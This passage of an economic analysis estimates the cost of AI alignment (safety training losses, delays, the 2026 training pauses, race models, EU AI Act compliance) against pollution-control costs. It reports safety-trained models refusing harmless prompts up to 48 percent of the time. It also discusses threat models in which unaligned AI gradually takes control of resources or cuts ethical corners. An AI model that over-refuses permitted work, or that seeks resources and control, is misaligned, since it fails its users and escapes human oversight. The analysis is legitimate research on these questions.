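The overlap is the inner product of the two changes, which is negative when they conflict. Suppose the safety change would move the model 3 units in a direction that has no effect on reasoning and 1 unit in a direction that makes reasoning worse. The correction keeps the 3 units and removes the 1. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation holds only for very small changes. Without the correction, the 7bn model scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 1.2 points lower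 on a programming test. So the correction explains only part of the advantage over earlier methods, and mixing reasoning exercises into the safety training also helped.

The gains are too small to show that safety training improves reasoning. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer there raises the five-test average by 0.67 points, more than the 14bn model's gain of 0.49.

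SAVeR² also made the models refuse too often. On three tests of harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous, the original 7bn model refused 5 percent and the SAVeR² version refused 48 percent. Adding harmless examples to training reduced this to 22 percent but slightly lowered the safety scores. The good reasoning scores in the table seem to belong to the version that refused 48 percent, since its safety scores match those in the table. Customers whose harmless requests are refused don't benefit from the reasoning ability that the model retained.

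In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a related correction on two general-purpose models, Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model on examples of safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Their correction removes any part of a safety change that would affect a small set of reference tasks. The table gives scores before training, after ordinary training and after corrected training.

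| Test | Llama: before | Ordinary | Corrected | Qwen: before | Ordinary | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
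| Helpful, honest and harmless answers (HHH) | 86.6 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Misleadingly altered text (AdvGLUE) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Average of the six | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |

Ordinary safety training lowered Llama's scores by 6.3 points on average and Qwen's by 5.1. The correction reduced these losses to 1.4 and 1.9 points. The effects varied widely between abilities, though. Ordinary training left Llama's general knowledge almost intact but cut its score for following instructions by more than a third, and the correction recovered only 60 percent of that loss. Qwen's general knowledge score fell slightly more with the correction than without it.

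The correction lengthens training, in one comparison from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, or about 60 percent. The developer accepts a somewhat higher one-time development tax in exchange for a lower performance tax on every later request. For a widely used model, that trade is almost certainly worthwhile.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other ways to reduce the loss, such as freezing the parameters most important for reasoning or using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds synthetic text about AI behavior to a model's initial training data, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

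Reviewers of this research disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and notes that methods to reduce it still leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) in effect argues that the studies measure different things and do not justify assuming that usefulness must suffer. The second view fits the results above better, since some scores rose after safety training. Leike also mentions cases where alignment training improved benchmark scores. But an occasional gain on one test does not show that alignment's gains generally offset its losses, just as Porter's case studies do not show that pollution rules generally pay for themselves.

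All these experiments used models much weaker than the best commercial ones of 2026. The Llama and Qwen models had also been through their makers' safety training, so the figures measure the alignment tax from adding more. The full tax on a leading model, compared with an unaligned version of it, could be larger or smaller.

### Why a benchmark point is not a cost share

A loss of 4 points on a test can't be read as a cost of 4 percent. To convert it, we need to know how much extra computing would bring the score back up. Suppose each doubling of inference computing adds the same number of points, which is roughly true of some tests over a limited range. Then:

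inference tax = 2^(points lost ÷ points gained per doubling) − 1

If doubling computing adds 8 points to a score, restoring 4 lost points takes 41 percent more computing. If doubling adds 4 points, the tax is 100 percent, and if it adds only 2, the tax is 300 percent. At Anthropic's 2026 ratio of serving costs to revenue, these taxes would cost 6, 15 and 44 percent of revenue. The same 4-point loss could therefore be a moderate expense or a ruinous one. The studies above do not report how much extra computing would raise the scores of the models they trained, so the losses they found can't yet be converted into taxes.

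Even the lowest of these figures is far above what ordinary manufacturers pay for pollution control. That figure probably overstates what a developer would spend, because few customers need the lost ability on every request. If only a tenth of requests need the extra computing, the 6 percent becomes 0.6 percent of revenue. Developers can also choose a safety method that reduces the model's ability less.

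Extra computing can't fix some losses in performance. A model that has forgotten a fact may still get it wrong after four attempts, and a model trained to refuse a type of question may refuse it every time. These losses cost the developer whatever revenue it loses when customers notice. That amount can't be worked out from a test score, because customers may not care about the tested ability, or may care about it much more than a drop of a few points would suggest.

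*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a mathematical definition of the tax. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which correspond to points in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that one direction in this space corresponds to safety and that each ability has its own direction. The tax rate, τ, measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space spanned by the ability directions, from 0 to 1. If training can move the points by a distance of at most B, the largest gain in safety that leaves every ability unchanged is B × √(1 − τ). With τ at 0.19, for example, training could achieve 90 percent of the possible safety gain without affecting any ability. Young divides τ into a part that shrinks as models get larger, because unrelated features no longer have to share space, and a part that remains because the tasks themselves overlap,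 as knowledge of chemistry overlaps with knowledge of poisons. Because τ is calculated by squaring the overlap, it is the same whether safety and ability conflict or reinforce each other. By Young's equation, an ability that points in the same direction as safety improves along with it, yet Young treats this as the case with the highest tax. The paper contains no new measurements, and even a reliable τ would need to be converted into computing or money.

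### The price of delay

Delay is easier to price, at least roughly. Suppose a developer's revenue grows at a steady rate and a delay shifts all of that growth to a later date. At any moment, the developer then earns what it would otherwise have earned d years earlier:

share of revenue lost = 1 − exp(−g × d)

Here g is the continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the factor by which revenue grows in a year. If revenue triples each year, g is 1.10, and a delay of two weeks (d = 2/52) costs 1 − exp(−0.042), or about 4 percent. The table adds longer delays. The three-month and nine-month delays come from Leike's figures, in which OpenAI took nine months to align GPT-3 and about three months to align a model once it could reuse its data and software.

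| Delay | Revenue grows 5% a year | Revenue triples each year | Revenue grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.2% | 4% | 8.5% |
| Three months | 1.2% | 24% | 44% |
| Nine months | 3.6% | 56% | 82% |

The last two columns are realistic for leading developers. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7bn in 2024 to $13.07bn in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and Anthropic's first-half revenue grew 14-fold between 2025 and 2026. A two-week delay that would barely matter to a steelmaker could therefore cost an AI developer more than its safety classifiers do. The loss shrinks as growth slows. At 5 percent annual growth, a two-week delay costs 0.2 percent of revenue.

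These percentages are upper bounds, because a developer that delays a new model keeps selling its existing ones. Revenue can also grow because more people learn to use a model or because the developer gets more computing power. If revenue is tripling each year and new models cause only half of that growth, a two-week delay costs about 2 percent of revenue instead of 4. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old suggests that new releases matter a lot, but many of the customers who switched to them would otherwise have kept paying for the older ones.

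A delay could cost more than the bound if customers switched to a rival in the meantime and never came back. Kokotajlo describes an extreme case in which the first system to reach a certain level improves so fast that no other project can catch up. In that case, a competing system could be twice as capable and half the price and still lose everything by arriving 100 days late. The formula would put the cost of that delay at 26 percent of revenue for a developer whose revenue triples each year.

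Leike warns that the work he timed will not align much more capable models, whose answers people may find hard to judge. Developers would then need new methods, which could lengthen the three-month delay again.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after security incidents involving their own models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's share prospectus also discloses that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

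OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10bn, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). At that rate, a two-week delay to everything the company sells would cost about 6 percent of revenue, or $0.6bn a quarter. TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8bn, up 45 percent in three months. If "several weeks" means four, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 11 percent of revenue, or $1.8bn a quarter.

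The pauses probably cost much less than that. Both companies paused only part of their training, and a pause delays a release only if the developer can't make up the time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, soon after its pause. Its revenue figures can't show whether the pause cost anything, because a 6 percent loss would only have reduced quarterly growth from about 60 percent to 50 percent.

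A pause can also leave computers idle. Anthropic spent at least $5.93bn on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $230m a week. Leaving all of this computing idle for two weeks would have wasted about $460m, or 2.8 percent of the company's revenue for the half-year. But Anthropic uses the same computers for research and for customers, and it had more demand than it could serve, so it could have recovered much of the cost by selling the spare computing.

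OpenAI also shelved the release of a more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, the Wall Street Journal reported. If that postponed all of the company's growth by three months, and revenue was still growing by half each quarter, the loss would be at most 33 percent of revenue. The real loss was surely far smaller, because OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra and did release another model that month. That model, GPT-6.1 Terra, is a cheaper one for routine tasks such as processing invoices, according to PYMNTS.

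The cost of a pause also depends on what rivals do. TheZvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too. If OpenAI and Anthropic both paused for the same two weeks, some of their revenue would arrive two weeks late, but neither would lose customers to the other.

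## Judging whether the comparison holds

Most of the alignment taxes that can be expressed as a share of revenue fall in the same range as ordinary compliance costs. The table compares them. Its AI figures use Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, except the cost of delay, which comes from the delay formula.

| Cost | Share | Denominator | Date | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running pollution controls, average US manufacturer | 0.62%, later 0.44% | Shipments | 1991, 2005 | Good: compulsory survey of thousands of plants |
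| Pollution control including new equipment, US petroleum industry | 2.7% | Shipments | 1991 | Good, but equipment spending varies by year |
| Air-quality rules, polluting plants in strict counties | 2.6–4.8% | Output from the same inputs | 1972–93 | Fair: depends on statistical corrections |
| Staff time spent on regulation, average US firm | 1.3–3.3% | Wages | 2002–14 | Fair: depends on how researchers score tasks |
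| Human trials of new drugs | Up to 17% | Revenue | 2013–19 | Weak: includes trials that firms would run anyway |
| Safety classifiers | 3.5%, later 0.15% | Revenue | 2025, 2026 | Fair: the developer's own estimates |
| A 10% inference tax | 1.5% | Revenue | 2026 | Good conversion of a hypothetical tax |
| Alignment work on new models | 1.8–7.3% | Revenue | 2026 | Weak: extends a guess about a 2022 model |
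| Two-week delay when revenue triples each year | Up to 4% | Revenue | 2026 | Weak: an upper bound |
| Restoring 4 points lost on a test | 6–44% | Revenue | 2026 | Very weak: assumes how scores respond to computing |

A developer may pay several of these taxes at once. The newer classifiers, the alignment work and a two-week delay together cost 6 to 11 percent of revenue. That is far more than the average manufacturer spends on pollution control and about as much as the invented plant's whole profit. But nearly all of the total comes from a guess and an upper bound, so we can conclude only that small taxes can add up to a large one.

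### What a 10 percent tax does to customers

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike suggests that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive. This assumes that the tax makes a developer 10 percent more expensive than its rivals. At Anthropic's 2026 ratio of serving costs to revenue, an inference tax would have to raise serving costs by about 68 percent to cost a tenth of revenue, because Anthropic charges customers far more than it spends on serving them. If competition forced it to halve its prices and its sales volume stayed the same, a 10 percent tax would cost 2.9 percent of its revenue instead of 1.5 percent.

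Leike's point about switching concerns customers, who can change AI suppliers by editing some software. A builder can also change steel suppliers without moving a steel mill, so the fair comparison is with the sales that manufacturers lose to cheaper rivals, not with the $60m cost of moving the invented plant. In the most mobile American industries, a cost of 1 percent of shipments reduced sales by about 2.7 percent. At that rate, an AI developer with a 1.5 percent cost would lose about 4 percent of its sales. AI customers may well switch more readily than buyers of manufactured goods, though nobody seems to have measured how readily.

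A developer with a high gross margin can also absorb the cost and keep its price unchanged, but it can't absorb a loss of quality this way. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose safety restrictions made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain the difference in adoption.

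### The strategy-stealing assumption

Losing customers is a problem for one company, but some alignment researchers worry about a larger loss, in which unaligned AI systems gradually gain control of the world's resources. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the idea that humans with aligned AI could prevent this by copying any strategy that unaligned AI might use to gain influence.

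Suppose humans control 99 percent of all resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group copied the AI's strategy, each should do as well as the AI, and humans would expect to keep 99 percent of the influence.

The copies do as well as the original only if the alignment tax is small. A one-off tax does limited damage. If alignment destroyed a tenth of the humans' resources once, their share would fall from 99 to 98.9 percent. A tax on growth is more dangerous because it compounds. Suppose unaligned AI doubles its resources every year and aligned AI increases its own by 90 percent. The unaligned share would grow from 1 percent to half in about 90 years. If aligned AI grew by only 50 percent a year, this would take 16 years.

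This standard is more demanding than a company's survival. A steelmaker can have slightly higher costs than its rivals for decades if it has some other advantage, such as being near its customers. In the strategy-stealing argument, humans' only advantage is their larger initial share, which permanently slower growth eventually eliminates. Humans may still have enough time to find an alignment method that slows growth less or to restrain the unaligned systems.

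Even an alignment tax of zero would not guarantee success. Critics have built a game in which two sides, A and B, have the same moves, but A cares more about avoiding a disaster. Either side can attack, which gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining both. Each side values its own victory at 3, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's at nothing. A moves first. If A waits, B will attack, which is worth 1.2 to A (0.6 × 2). Attacking is worth 1.8 to A (0.6 × 3), but surrendering, which lets B win, is worth 2, so A surrenders. Aligned AI could be in A's position if it shared its users' fear of a catastrophe and its rivals did not.

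Kokotajlo raises the related worry that some unaligned systems will cut ethical corners that aligned systems won't. He thinks the gains may be small, in which case they would matter only if competition on cost and performance were extremely intense.

### Whether one developer pays or all of them

A law usually binds every firm that sells in a market, while a single developer may choose to pay an alignment tax that its rivals avoid. The difference matters even when the cost is the same. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that use an AI model and compete with one another. He uses the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and prices adjust until customers buy it all. A firm's output is:

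output = (2 − γ − (2 + γ(m − 2)) × own cost + γ × sum of rivals' costs) ÷ ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

Here m is the number of firms, and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Costs are per unit, on a scale where 1 is the price at which nobody buys. Profit is proportional to the square of output.

The same formula gives a profit margin of 21 percent to each of three AI developers with very similar products (γ = 0.9) and unit costs of 0.5. The table shows the effect of a safety cost equal to 1.5 percent or 10 percent of the original price. The first is like a 10 percent inference tax at Anthropic in 2026, and the second is the figure Leike supposes. A per-use cost, such as running classifiers, rises with every request, while a lump sum, such as a round of alignment training, doesn't depend on how much the developer sells.

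| Who pays, and how | 1.5% cost: output | 1.5% cost: profit | 10% cost: output | 10% cost: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, per use | −5.0% | −9.7% | −33% | −56% |
| All three, per use | −1.9% | −3.8% | −13% | −24% |
| One developer, lump sum | No change | −7.2% | No change | −48% |

When all three developers pay the 1.5 percent cost, each loses about two-fifths as much profit as a developer that pays alone. A lump sum reduces a developer's profit but doesn't drive away customers, because it doesn't make another request more expensive to serve. A developer that pays the 10 percent cost alone loses a third of its output and more than half of its profit. This supports Leike's concern about a 10 percent price difference, although the developer survives. The losses would be larger if developers competed directly on price, and a developer that was already losing money might not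 survive them.

The manufacturing record is a poor guide to what happens when one AI developer acts alone, because most of it covers rules that applied to all competitors. Rules that applied to only some competitors, such as the strict air-quality rules in some American counties, had larger effects. A safety law could make AI more like ordinary regulated industries, at least within the country or bloc that passed it.

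### Delay in a race

A steelmaker that opens a mill two weeks late mostly loses two weeks of sales, but an AI developer delayed by two weeks may also lose its place in a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that divide their computing between improving their models, safety research and serving customers. They race from AI that automates software work on machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe in which all three would lose everything.

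If one laboratory is d months behind two level rivals, its chance of winning the prize is:

chance = exp(−0.075 × d) ÷ (exp(−0.075 × d) + 2)

In this model, a laboratory with no delay has a 33.3 percent chance of winning. A two-week delay reduces that to 32.6 percent, three months to 28.5 percent and a year to 16.9 percent. The winner receives half of the industry's final value, and all the laboratories share the other half equally. A three-month delay therefore reduces a laboratory's expected earnings by about 7 percent, and a year's delay reduces them by about 25 percent.

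These losses look bearable, but they strongly affect how fast the laboratories choose to go. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for all three, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference arises because a laboratory that slows down alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. The rest arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the risk that its own speed creates.

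In Gan's main scenario, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the risk falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

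These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose 0.075 so that the model would reproduce an assumed speed. When he starts from a 25 percent risk, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also gives laboratories no income from customers during the race. When Gan requires each laboratory to devote 25 percent of its computing to safety, they put the other 75 percent into improving their models and serve no customers. No real company could afford that, so the model is of little use for estimating the alignment tax that a business could bear. It is useful to the comparison because it shows that safety spending and speed are separate choices. Even with a quarter of all computing devoted to safety, the risk in the main scenario is 54 percent, because the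 laboratories respond by racing faster.

How much delay matters, compared with higher cost or lost performance, depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo describes one scenario in which AI takes over the economy gradually, over decades. Arriving first hardly matters in that scenario, but cheaper and more capable systems spread, so a lasting cost difference is the greater danger. In another scenario, rival factions compete for power through strategy and propaganda. They need the most capable AI advisers and can afford to pay more for them, so lost performance would do the most harm. The same 5 percent tax could therefore be harmless in one scenario and decisive in another.

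### If safety gets harder as models improve

Pollution surveys recorded what existing plants paid to meet existing rules. The alignment tax that matters most may be on systems that nobody has built, and its size depends on whether safety gets harder as models become more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, represent this with two equations:

performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

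safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer's work is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The important term is θ, because if it is positive, every gain in performance makes the system harder to keep safe.

Suppose a developer uses 5 percent of its computing for safety, and safety and performance respond equally to computing (α = β). The table shows the share it would later need to use for safety to keep the odds of a disaster unchanged.

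| Value of θ | Today | After 10 times more computing for performance | After 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 14% | 34% |

An alignment tax of 5 percent today could therefore become almost any size later. It could fall, as the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers did. It could also rise, because an AI developer may face a harder safety problem with each new model, whereas a factory that installs a filter usually faces the same pollution problem the next year. No one has reliably measured θ for leading systems.

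The equations also show why making computing more expensive for everyone can either improve or reduce safety. Developers respond to higher prices by buying less computing for both safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers this improves safety only if θ is greater than α ÷ β, meaning that the danger avoided by building weaker systems outweighs the loss of safety research. Even with perfect data on costs, their model would not show whether safety would improve, because that depends on how safety and performance scale.

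They also consider subsidies, which could help a developer bear its alignment tax. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win the race and still spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse if it leads the rival to cut corners to keep up. The researchers checked that these patterns held by calculating the outcome for many combinations of values, but did not prove them mathematically.

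A high tax may matter less for work that AI systems do inside a company. Leike considers using AI for alignment research, where the aligned system doesn't have to win customers. If computing for this research would cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 percent tax would raise that share to only 11 percent. He warns that the tax could compound if each generation were harder to align than the last. Delay would still matter, because developers would have to slow down if alignment research fell behind.

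### When customers want safety

An alignment tax can also be negative, since a safer product may be worth more. In Jensen and colleagues' equations, θ is low or negative when only safe systems perform well in the market. Their example is self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are safe. InstructGPT is similar because customers preferred a model that followed their instructions.

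Tsoy shows how such a preference could lead companies to pay for safety. In his model, one developer supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the system gives bad legal advice, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation. Its cost for each unit of business is:

unit cost = a + b ÷ (safety data)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained system, b is the extra cost of accidents without additional safety data, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as the firm adds data. The cost of accidents rises with sales, but a firm pays for the data only once, so larger markets justify more spending on safety. If β is 1, doubling the market leads a firm to buy 41 percent more data. Its safety spending as a share of sales and its accident cost per sale both fall by 29 percent.

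In this model, competition doesn't necessarily reduce spending on safety. The businesses generally buy more safety data than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The AI developer may spend too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. It spends more when customers pay a fixed subscription than when they pay by the amount of text processed, because a fixed fee doesn't discourage use. A legal minimum for safety never reduces the total invested, but a very strict one could lead firms to stop using AI or drive the developer out of the market.

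These results support the comparison with ordinary business costs only for harms that customers notice and will pay to avoid. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety data never makes the system less useful. A travel agency has a good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives accurate advice, but much less reason to pay for research that makes a disaster affecting everyone slightly less likely. Manufacturers had a similarly weak reason to reduce pollution, since most of the people who breathed the smoke were not their customers.

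### What AI laws are expected to cost

The cost of complying with an AI law is the closest real counterpart to an environmental compliance cost. There are several estimates of this cost for the European Union's AI Act, most of them forecasts that its supporters or critics made before its requirements applied.

The best-known estimate of AI compliance costs, 17 percent of investment in the affected systems, comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels research institute, and two consulting firms. According to CEPS (2021), this is an upper bound that applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, and doesn't subtract the cost of what firms would have done anyway. The study assumed that about 10 percent of AI systems would bear the cost. If those systems received 10 percent of investment,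 compliance would cost at most 1.7 percent of all AI investment.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's AI Act, estimated that the law would cost European businesses €31bn over five years, including €10.9bn in 2025. CEPS replied that the think tank had probably applied the 17 percent compliance cost to all AI investment. Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the estimate, told Tech Monitor that the Commission's assumption of 10 percent coverage was arbitrary and that the law's high-risk categories covered up to 35 percent of the economy. His objection is a fair challenge to the Commission's figure, but it doesn't justify applying the cost to all AI investment. If CEPS is right about the method, the total would fall from €31bn to about €11bn with 35 percent coverage, or €3.1bn with 10 percent.

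The figure for 2025 would fall from €10.9bn to €3.8bn or €1.1bn. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports an industry association's later estimate of about €3.3bn a year, which lies between the two lower figures.

The two sides also disagreed about the baseline. Mueller included the cost of a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking a firm's work, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI already have one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Whether to include it depends on the firm, since a start-up without such a system would have to pay for one, while a medical device maker that already has one would pay almost nothing extra.

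Critics also made the cost look large by comparing it with profit rather than sales. Portfolio Adviser quotes Mueller's claim that the law would reduce a European firm's profit by 40 percent. For a firm with a 10 percent profit margin, that is 4 percent of sales.

For developers of the largest models, the estimates are much lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) examined the strictest draft rules, which required developers to evaluate their models, involve outside experts and document the results. It estimated that compliance would cost about €1m for a model like GPT-4, including outside evaluators, paperwork and an assumed five extra staff working on evaluation for about four months.

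The Future Society compared this cost with everything a developer would invest, including the full price of the chips. But a developer can reuse the chips for later models, so the last column of the table spreads the cost of chips and other hardware over four years and counts only one year's share.

| Model | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment | Share with hardware spread over four years |
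|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model studied | €61m | €0.8m | 1.34% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 | €457m | €1.0m | 0.22% | 0.7% |
| Largest model studied | €1,993m | €1.4m | 0.07% | 0.3% |

These shares are similar to the shares manufacturers spend on pollution control, but they cover only part of an alignment tax. The Future Society counted the cost of showing that a model is safe and left out safety training and testing that developers already did. It also assumed that tenfold more computing would make internal evaluation take only a third longer, which is largely why the share falls steeply for larger models. If the difficulty of making models safe grows faster than that, the share could rise instead.

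The analysis also leaves out delay. If evaluation postponed a release by two weeks, the lost revenue could be far more than €1m. The upper bound on revenue lost to such a delay at OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 was about $0.6bn. The organization favored stricter rules, which gave it a reason to present the cost as small, but it made some cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation.

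Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for American state laws on the most advanced AI, such as California's 2025 law, which requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. If complying took 50 people at $400,000 a year each, it would cost $20m a year, or about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. The number of staff is illustrative, but even ten times as many would cost less than 1 percent of revenue.

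A fixed cost takes up a much larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI industry study that puts the yearly cost of the EU rules at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. That is 0.3 percent of revenue for a company with sales of €100m and 10 percent for one with sales of €3m. Such a cost may keep newcomers out, as in the cement industry.
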